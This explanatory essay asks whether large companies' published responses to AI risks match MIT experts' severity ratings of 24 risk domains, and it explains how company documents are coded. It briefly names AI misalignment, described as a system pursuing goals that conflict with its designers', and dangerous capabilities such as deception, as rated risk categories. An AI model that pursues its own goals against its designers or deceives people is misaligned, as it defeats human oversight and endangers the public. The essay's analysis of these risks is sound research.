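# Are AI developers' published safety responses proportionate to the risks as experts rate them?

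## What is being compared, and why?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) write about its dangers in annual reports to shareholders, policy statements, and the technical documents that accompany new AI models. Separately, researchers survey specialists on how likely various harms from AI are and how bad they would be. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has set out to compare these publications with the survey results to see whether companies respond more to the risks that specialists consider worse.

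In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The concentration of power and resources among the owners of powerful AI systems ranked fourth by expected severity. Overreliance on AI, such as trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency, ranked 20th. If companies shared these priorities, their documents should show more work on concentration of power than on overreliance. But a company that sells chatbots might well publish more on overreliance, because it can look for that fault in its own product, while the concentration of power is partly a consequence of that product selling well.

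The comparison uses an expert rating of each risk and the company's published response to it. An expert rating is a panel's judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is. A published response is anything the company makes public about the risk. The weakest responses only acknowledge the risk, stating that it exists or matters to the company. Stronger responses describe a mitigation, which is an action meant to make the harm less likely or less severe, and the strongest also include evidence that the mitigation works.

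The comparison also depends on how much responsibility falls to each company. A bank that licenses a chatbot usually cannot retrain the model behind it, so the bank's silence about the model's hidden goals means less than the developer's silence would. Saeri and colleagues break responsibility into obligation (how far an actor should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). But they asked their panel for a single score covering all three, so the results don't distinguish a company that could help from one that caused the problem. The panel placed the heaviest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the wider public the most exposed.

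That split is a large part of the reason for making the comparison. Most of the people who could be hurt cannot prevent the harm themselves. They also cannot see inside the companies that can prevent it, so published documents are much of the evidence they have.

### Risk, severity and expected harm

A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The usual way to combine them is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected harm:

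expected harm = (probability₁ × loss₁) + (probability₂ × loss₂) + …

Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of costing $10 billion, and another has a 50% chance of costing $20 million. The expected harm is $100 million for the first and $10 million for the second, so the first is ten times as large a risk even though it is much less likely to happen.

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, builds on this idea. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, the standard advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. In the example, the first hazard should get about ten times the effort. The reasoning is that money and staff are finite, so effort spent on a small risk is unavailable for a large one. But the advice concerns effort, which a company's publications may not reflect. A company could follow the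 advice fully but look negligent to outsiders because it published nothing, or do little and look responsible because it published a lot.

AI adds a further difficulty because many of its harms, such as a rigged election, have no price. The MIT panel used a five-level severity scale, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and each level has descriptions for ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. At level 3 (substantial), physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties and financial loss means $1 million to $100 million. Level 5 means more than 1 million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. For each risk, each expert divided 100% probability among the five levels, and the mean severity is the average level weighted by those probabilities.

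This average can differ enormously from expected harm because the steps on the scale are unequal. Each of the lower levels covers losses up to about a hundred times larger than the level before, and the top level has no upper limit. A risk that is certain to produce level 3 harm and a risk with even odds of level 1 and level 5 both have a mean severity of 3, but the first costs at most $100 million, while the second costs at least $50 billion on average, or at least 500 times as much. Deciding where effort should go therefore requires the probability of catastrophic harm as well as the mean, and the study reports both. Even with both, the conversion to expected harm is rough. Saeri and colleagues concede that the descriptions at each level may not be equally severe across areas of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

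### The 24 risk domains

Experts' ratings and developers' documents can be compared only if both refer to the same list of risks. The list used here comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected existing classifications of AI risk, extracted every risk they contained, and sorted the results into categories. They took the categories from a published classification and revised them where the extracted risks did not fit. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 entries from 74 source documents. The researchers could place 87% of the entries in a category, and the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

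The repository sorts its 24 categories into seven groups. It calls the groups "domains" and the categories "subdomains", but Saeri and colleagues call the latter "risk domains", which is more convenient.

| Group | Risk domains | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | A hiring system treats applicants differently by race or gender |
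| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities | A model memorises personal data and leaks it |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality | A chatbot inadvertently gives a user false medical facts |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams | A criminal uses AI to impersonate someone the victim trusts |
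| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | Data centres consume large amounts of energy |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | A system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers |

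Some of these categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers the abilities themselves, such as deception or skill at hacking, whether the harm comes through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The repository puts each risk in the single most relevant category, which works for a database but can mislead when counting company statements. A developer that writes ten pages on safeguards against biological weapons could get credit in one category and appear to have said nothing about the other.

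The domains also differ in kind. Loss of privacy is a harm, and a company can test for it and publish the result. Competitive dynamics, the race among developers and states that tempts them to release unsafe systems, is a condition that makes other harms more likely. It is much less clear how a single company could mitigate a race, other than by slowing down or agreeing with its rivals to do so.

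The list also doesn't show how important each risk is. When the repository first came out, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that 63% of the source documents mentioned unfair discrimination and only 12% mentioned competitive dynamics. The expert panel later placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. So how often authors write about a risk is a poor substitute for asking people how bad it is, and that presumably holds for company authors too.

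### What companies publish

The annual report is the most formal of the documents. The law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to file one with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, on a form called the 10-K. As the Autonomy Institute (2025) explains, its "Risk Factors" section must set out the material risks that could hurt the business. The report is legally binding and widely available, but it is slightly less relevant here because it is written for investors and covers risks to the company, which are not the same as risks from its products. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading US firms, flagged AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern, cited by 38% of companies, was damage to reputation.

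A company can therefore fill in the form correctly and still omit a risk that experts consider serious, if the harm would fall on other people. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) studied how closely the AI risks in US filings match broader concerns in society. Harm to the public sometimes leads to lawsuits or regulation that hurt the company. But it is not obvious how a gradual concentration of power, for example, would cause a loss for the shareholders of the firm that gains that power.

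An AI policy sets out the principles or rules for a company's own use or development of AI. It is mainly of interest to employees, customers and business partners, though not all of them get to see it. Thomson Reuters reported that 76% of companies with an AI strategy described management-level oversight, while only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. Such a policy is generally a voluntary commitment, which an outsider would struggle to enforce.

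Two further kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards, come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In a safety framework, a developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. It might, for instance, promise tighter security once tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a weapon. In a system card, the developer reports the tests it ran on a particular model, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Both are technical, and outside researchers, regulators and business customers are the likeliest to read them closely. They address the harms that the expert panel rated much more directly than a 10-K does. They are also the main evidence on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which file no 10-K because their shares do not trade publicly.

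Their legal standing is less settled. Developers first wrote these documents largely as voluntary self-governance, and TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes most AI governance frameworks worldwide as voluntary or principle-based, with limited enforcement. One exception is California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The same promise may therefore be legally binding in some places but not others.

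The choice of documents can decide the result of a comparison. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) reviewed the financial, sustainability and AI-specific reports of 50 companies, and excluded websites and publicity material. That is sensible for a study of what investors learn, but it would make a company that explains its safeguards mainly on its website look worse than it is.

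### Where the comparison came from

The MIT group released the repository in August 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*, it then held 777 risks from 43 source documents, in 23 domains. The researchers later added multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. The immediate purpose was to provide a shared vocabulary, because even the most thorough earlier classification covered only 70% of the domains. Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT FutureTech research group, said in MIT CSAIL's announcement that the team also planned to use the finished checklist to look for shortcomings in how organisations respond, such as everyone focusing on one type of risk while "overlooking others of similar importance".

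The same announcement said that experts would next rate the risks. The team would then analyse public documents from influential AI developers and large companies to see whether they had responded, and whether their responses were proportionate to the experts' concerns. The ratings came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. When the results appeared in June 2026, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) said the next phase of the research would test whether responses were proportionate.

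The researchers committed to the comparison about two years before they published the ratings, so they did not choose it because the ratings made companies look bad. However, largely the same team built the risk categories, ran the expert survey and planned the company analysis. The comparison needs a common list of risks, and this arrangement provides one, but it also means that a badly drawn category distorts both the ratings and the reading of company documents.

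## How have experts rated the risks from AI?

The expert ratings come from the MIT group's Delphi study, which ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers sent the experts charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous written reasons for them. This lets experts find out when they disagree only because they read a definition differently. Anonymity also makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague.

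### Who took part

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, think tank or government agency, or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people volunteer through a public form. They tracked responses only for the emails and nominations. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

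About 109 of the 272 panelists (40%) seem to have come through the public form and the networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the call and ignored it. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk probably worry about it more than their peers do, and Saeri and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. Of the 272 panelists, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

Among those who gave an affiliation, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine people (4%) worked at frontier AI companies, which makes the ratings more independent of the companies being compared but also means that few raters had seen such a company's safeguards from the inside. About 79% came from North America or Europe, and two people came from Africa. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that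 it did not influence the data or the analysis.

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varies by risk. Lack of transparency had 163 raters, dangerous capabilities 120, weapons and cyberattacks 84, and environmental harm 34.

### What the question asked

For each risk, the experts estimated how likely each of the five levels of harm was over the next five years, up to late 2030, under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further mitigations aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a strict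 licensing law.

The top level, catastrophic harm, covers events as different as a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, and a total surveillance state in which nobody dies. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech instructed the experts to rate it by the most severe one.

The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey pointed out that this was too low, since some of the risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below ending at $10 billion, so losses between the two, such as $50 billion, don't fall into any level.

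The question also leaves unclear whether experts should add up losses from separate events. One panellist commented that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, the catastrophic threshold, even though no single event would look like a catastrophe. An expert who adds up losses this way could reasonably give a much higher answer than one who pictures a single disaster.

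Another panellist asked whether "harm" meant all the harm done with AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The panellist's example was a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some of them die. But if the alternative were an expensive blood test that these patients couldn't get, the formula may not have made them worse off. Leaving the meaning of "harm" unclear is a serious gap in a study of AI risk, because as AI spreads into hospitals, banks and armies, it will play some part in most of what goes wrong there.

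### The results

The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were as follows. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Risk domain | Experts rating it | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
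| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, its mean severity rating for each risk was between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower. It still gave all 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophe, and five a more than 10% chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

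The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, or redrawing the panel at random many times and recording how much the average changes. The intervals therefore indicate how much the result might differ with another group of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are systematically wrong.

The averages can also mislead, because the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. In an invented example, 80 out of 100 experts say 5% and the other 20 say 85%. The average is 21%, almost the same as the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, but none of the experts believes anything close to it. A few high estimates may also explain why no risk averaged below 5%. One panellist wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years and gave it only a small probability. If most experts gave catastrophe a 1% or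 2% chance and a few gave it a much higher one, the average could still reach 5%.

The probabilities of the 18 risks can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. An AI-designed virus that a hostile state releases during an arms race could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics at once. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one. But anyone who accepts 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has to accept at least 21.5% for AI as a whole.

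Mitigations lowered the experts' estimates most for the risks that started highest. Estimates for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics each dropped by about 10 percentage points, weapons and cyberattacks by 9, and AI misalignment by 8, to 9%. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether this means that effort is most effective on these risks. The experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, or known of work already under way, or their estimates may have dropped further because they started higher.

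### Who is responsible, and who gets hurt

The experts rated seven kinds of actor for responsibility and vulnerability on a scale of 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. For responsibility, the median rating was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk for developers of general-purpose AI, and also for governments, regulators and standards bodies. It was 2 or 3 for most risks for members of the public affected by AI. For vulnerability, users and the public were rated 4 or 5, and developers, who could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, were rated 3 or 4. Companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data were rated 2 for vulnerability to most risks.

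Experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and enough experts chose the median itself (they give this cut-off as 60% in one place and 50% in another). Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met this test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

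Some panellists did not accept that developers should carry most of the responsibility. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, and said that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will make blunt knives and attackers will use clubs. Another wanted cloud providers to carry more of the responsibility, because many smaller developers switch on the provider's tool for detecting bias and trust that it works. Saeri and colleagues point out that better data would not resolve disputes like these, which concern who ought to act, whereas disagreement about vulnerability is mostly about facts.

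A larger difficulty in comparing the ratings with company documents is that developers can be highly responsible for a risk without having an obvious remedy. For dangerous capabilities, a developer can test the model, restrict access and guard against theft, and by the time a customer notices a problem it may be too late. For power centralization, Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in the model won't work, because the problem arises from market structure and belongs to competition policy and labour protection. A developer could still publish useful information, such as who controls the company, but it has no equivalent of a safety test to report.

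The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are, and put information, finance and national security highest overall. It rated finance highly vulnerable to fraud and scams, and health care to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. A bank that writes mainly about fraud may therefore have its priorities right, even though fraud is not among the five most severe risks overall.

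### How firm is the ranking?

The mean severities of the top five risks range from 3.44 to 3.49, a difference of 0.05 points. Pragmatic mitigations changed every risk's rating by at least seven times as much. The differences among the top five are therefore too small to justify a company doing more about competitive dynamics than about power centralization.

The risks differ more clearly in their rated chance of catastrophe. The intervals still overlap, but that alone doesn't prove the risks are equal. In a rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the groups of raters as independent, dangerous capabilities and false information differ by about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

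Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe also changes the order. False information is fifth by mean severity but seventh at best on this measure, with AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) moving above it. This is probably because experts expected false information to do substantial or severe harm fairly reliably and catastrophic harm less often. Whether a developer should worry more about false information or misalignment therefore depends on whether one cares about the typical outcome or the worst one.

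A separate question gives a third ranking. It asked all the experts, whatever their field, to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Overreliance came 8th on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that are prominent outside their own field, or cared about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for instance, is hard to rate on a scale based on deaths, financial losses and institutional collapse.

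The severity ratings have a weakness that this question avoids. Experts rated only the fields they knew, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues note. The ranking doesn't change if they all exaggerate by the same amount, but if weapons specialists exaggerate more than privacy specialists, weapons will rank too high, and readers can't detect this from the ratings alone.

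The ratings for one category, AI welfare, are unusable. The severity scale has no entry for harm to AI systems themselves, so experts struggled to rate this category, and some said their scores reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues leave it out of their main charts and warn against treating its low rating as a sign that it is unimportant. A company that publishes work on AI welfare shouldn't lose credit because of that score.

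In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. They use 10% only as a reference level, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it, which makes the count of 18 of 24 fragile. Elsewhere in the paper, and in MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they make the stronger argument that many risk frameworks would class a 10% chance as intolerable. MIT Sloan used a heading that placed the risks far above standard thresholds. The footnote is a better guide to how far the numbers can be relied on.

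Three risks rank in the top five by mean severity, chance of catastrophe and concern: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. With mitigations, experts still put the chance of catastrophe from each above 10%. For competitive dynamics, that chance drops to 7% with mitigations, and the risk isn't among the top five concerns. For environmental harm, it stays at 12%, but that estimate comes from only 34 people.

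### What forecasters say

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They could instead have asked superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. That difference is hard to measure here because the forecasting groups asked different questions.

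The closest comparable estimate for deaths is from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024). Its members' combined estimate was a 10% chance that, at some point in the next ten years, AI would kill more than a million people in a single year. If the risk is constant over time, that is about 5% over five years for all AI risks together. The MIT panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone was about four times as high, but it also counted financial and political harm.

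Part of the difference comes from how the two groups averaged. Samotsvety's six answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high answers than a simple average does, and got 9.7%. Because the answers vary so widely, a simple average, which the MIT group used, would have been almost twice as high, at 17%.

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert and superforecaster both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. As a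 rough guide, multiplying these medians puts the chance of such an event by 2031 at about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

These numbers are lower than the MIT panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, even though LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is far easier to meet than the MIT panel's million, and the financial threshold is the same. Either the MIT panel was considerably more pessimistic, or much of its 21.5% comes from harms that LEAP's question didn't cover, such as gradual losses or the collapse of democracy. In a separate question about democracy, LEAP's median expert expected about as many authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040 as today, unless AI progressed rapidly. This suggests that at most a minority of experts expect a global democratic collapse by 2030.

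Estimates are much lower still under stricter definitions of catastrophe. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophes from AI, pandemics and other causes. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing one by 2030, and experts gave it 0.35%. The experts' figure is about one-sixtieth of the MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, but the two don't contradict each other, because the tournament's death toll is 800 times larger.

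The tournament's organisers offered prizes for accuracy and persuasion, hoping that the experts and superforecasters would come to agree, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. By the end, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

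The evidence so far doesn't support trusting the superforecasters more than the experts, despite their record. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, both underestimated progress, superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* cites three tests of language models. Experts had given the scores that models went on to achieve chances of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Someone can be right about test scores and wrong about catastrophes, but a person who underestimates how capable AI will become will probably underestimate some of its dangers too.

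These estimates depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. The MIT survey didn't specify a speed, so each expert had to assume one, and two experts who agreed about how dangerous a given system would be could still give very different ratings. Assumptions have also shifted since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

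A different panel of experts would still disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The ratings as a yardstick for companies

The main reason to use the MIT ratings is that they cover all the risks on one scale. Forecasting groups have asked about only a few outcomes, mostly large numbers of deaths, so their forecasts don't help in deciding whether a developer should spend more on privacy or on fraud. Records of past incidents can't cover harms that haven't happened yet. Developers could rank the risks themselves, but they have an interest in the result.

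Asking whether companies neglect the serious risks requires only the order of the risks, or even a rough division into higher and lower. If the true chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is 2%, not 21%, the panel was badly wrong about the number, but it may still have been right that weapons deserve more attention than most other risks. The low forecasts from other groups therefore don't rule out using the ratings this way, though they would matter much more to a claim that companies do too little about AI risk overall.

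A harder objection is that the ratings measure the risk that remains after companies' existing efforts, because business as usual includes everything they were already doing in 2025. If developers have worked hard on filtering toxic content and the filters work, experts would rate toxic content as a minor risk. The developers' long reports about their filters would then look like misplaced effort, even though that effort is the reason for the low rating. Ideally, the panel would also have rated each risk with no mitigations, but it didn't.

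The ratings also don't show how much a company could reduce each risk, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which mitigations work or what they cost. They point out that a catastrophic risk with no known remedy calls for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix. A developer with a limited budget might do more good by working on the moderate risk. And because the panel rated the harm from all AI in the world, its ratings are of little use for judging a company that contributes only slightly to a risk, like the bank with a licensed chatbot.

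These objections are weaker for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their systems are the ones that could plausibly help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the panel held these companies highly responsible for nearly every risk. Dangerous capabilities and weapons also rank near the top on every measure, so the choice of measure would not excuse a frontier developer for publishing little about them. For most of the other 22 risks, a difference of a few places in the ranking is too small to judge any company by.

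## How are company documents turned into data?

To compare company documents with the expert ratings, researchers need a table with a row for each company and a column for each risk. Each cell records whether, or how well, the company responds to that risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) filled in such a table for 200 of the world's largest companies and the 24 risk domains, a total of 4,800 cells. They coded the documents, that is, they assigned passages of text to fixed categories by written rules so that they could count and compare them.

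### Building the table

The researchers took the world's 100 largest companies by stock-market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Each randomly drawn company represents nine in that range, so the researchers can also estimate figures for the largest 1,000. Only listed companies have a stock-market value, so the sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

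In January and February 2026, the researchers searched each company's website and kept up to 80 results per company. They also had a language model search for more documents. A language model then screened the 13,999 search results for relevance, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each. The reviewer read in full the documents the model recommended but only scanned the ones it rejected, so the study is more likely to have missed relevant documents than to have included irrelevant ones.

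This left 539 documents, fewer than three per company on average, including an annual report from every company. The number varied a lot between companies. Thompson gave a range of 1 to 16 in an earlier presentation of the project, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*. A company with 16 documents has many more chances to mention a risk than one with a single document.

The researchers searched the documents for keywords about AI and its risks, and a language model recorded which risks the company acknowledged in each matching passage. Searching by keyword saves a lot of reading, but it could miss a bank that writes about "automated credit decisions" if none of the keywords appears. Human reviewers then checked the result for every company and every risk. Each result is a yes or a no, so one sentence about a risk counts as much as ten pages.

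Human review catches many errors, but a reviewer who sees the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it. Such a review also doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree, which is the usual test of whether coding rules are clear.

In June 2026, the researchers invited companies to correct errors or add missing documents. They found contact details for 178 companies and successfully delivered emails to 173, of which 16 (9%) replied. Corrections will mostly make companies look better, because a company has good reason to point out a statement that the researchers overlooked but little reason to complain that they gave it too much credit. The other 157 may have ignored the email, so their silence doesn't mean that they accept the results.

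The data and code are public, so anyone can recheck the results. This is useful because some of MIT FutureTech's funders are among the companies in the study, although Saeri and colleagues report that none of these funders influenced it.

### One passage, two coders

Thompson shows a passage from a company document under the heading "Protecting against cyber risk". The company writes that "bad actors can exploit AI to scale their operations" and to make attacks such as scams or phishing (fake messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) more effective. It also says that AI itself can "introduce new cyber vulnerabilities".

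A coder could reasonably assign this passage to "fraud and scams" and "AI security vulnerabilities". A second coder might see phishing as a way to break into networks and choose "weapons and cyberattacks" instead of "fraud and scams". They might also disagree about "AI security vulnerabilities", which fits well if the company means that attackers can manipulate its AI systems, but much less well if it means that programmers who use AI write less secure software. A lenient coder might take the word "protecting" in the heading as a sign that the company is doing something, although the passage describes only the threat.

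The disagreement about phishing can change a study's conclusion, because the company has acknowledged one of the experts' five most severe risks only if phishing counts as a cyberattack rather than as fraud. The category "Weapons and cyberattacks" is also so broad that a company that has considered only phishing gets the same credit as one that has considered biological weapons. The experts presumably had more than phishing in mind when they rated the category so severe.

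Simple percentages make coders look more consistent than they are. In the example, both coders chose AI security vulnerabilities, one added fraud and the other added cyberattacks. They agree on 22 of the 24 domains, or 92%, but mostly because neither of them thought that the passage was about environmental harm, toxic content and so on. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

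kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each picked 2 of the 24 domains at random would agree on whether a domain applies about 85% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.847) ÷ (1 − 0.847), or about 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A real study would calculate kappa over hundreds of passages, but the gap between 92% and 0.45 shows why high percentage agreement is not enough when most risks are absent from most passages.

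### Four levels of response

Coders also have to decide how strong a response is. The following invented sentences from a bank illustrate a simple four-level scale.

| Level of response | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The company names the risk | "Criminals may use AI to imitate our staff on the phone." |
| It commits to act | "We will protect our customers from AI-enabled scams." |
| It describes a mitigation | "Before any transfer above $10,000, we call the customer back on a registered number." |
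| It gives evidence that the mitigation works | "Losses to impersonation fell by 40% in the branches that introduced call-backs, and did not change in the others." |

In the MIT company study, Saeri and colleagues use only the lowest level, counting any acknowledgement of a risk, whether or not the company describes its response. Even by this standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks.

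A company can describe a mitigation without naming a risk. "We test every model before release" might refer to bias, hacking, false information or all of them. A study of which risks companies acknowledge can't count this sentence, even though it describes more action than a vague remark that AI may be biased.

The choice of level can change the results a lot. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) coded 684 US federal documents on AI, such as bills, executive orders and agency guidance, for the same 24 risks. They rated a document's coverage of a risk as minimal if it contained no more than a few sentences on the risk and no specific measures, and as good if it set out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it had good coverage,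 so counting mentions would show more than twice as much coverage as counting described measures.

The choice of level can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies name discrimination and 10 of them describe a mitigation for it, while 20 name weapons and cyberattacks and 15 of them describe a mitigation. Discrimination ranks higher if researchers count the companies that name each risk, but weapons and cyberattacks rank higher if they count the companies that describe a mitigation. Someone could pick the first count to show that companies neglect the most severe risks, or the second to defend them. Researchers should therefore choose the level before they see the results, or report results for every level.

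Assigning the top level takes the most judgement. A bank that reports lower fraud losses after introducing call-backs hasn't shown that the call-backs were responsible, because losses may have fallen at every bank. The invented example counts as evidence because it includes branches without call-backs for comparison. Such evidence is rarely available for catastrophic risks. A safeguard against biological weapons, for example, has no record of prevented attacks, so a developer can only report indirect evidence, such as how often expert testers got past it.

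### Coverage and quality

Researchers can code a company's documents for coverage by recording which risks they mention. They can also judge how good the described practices are by scoring them against a rubric, a written description of what each grade requires.

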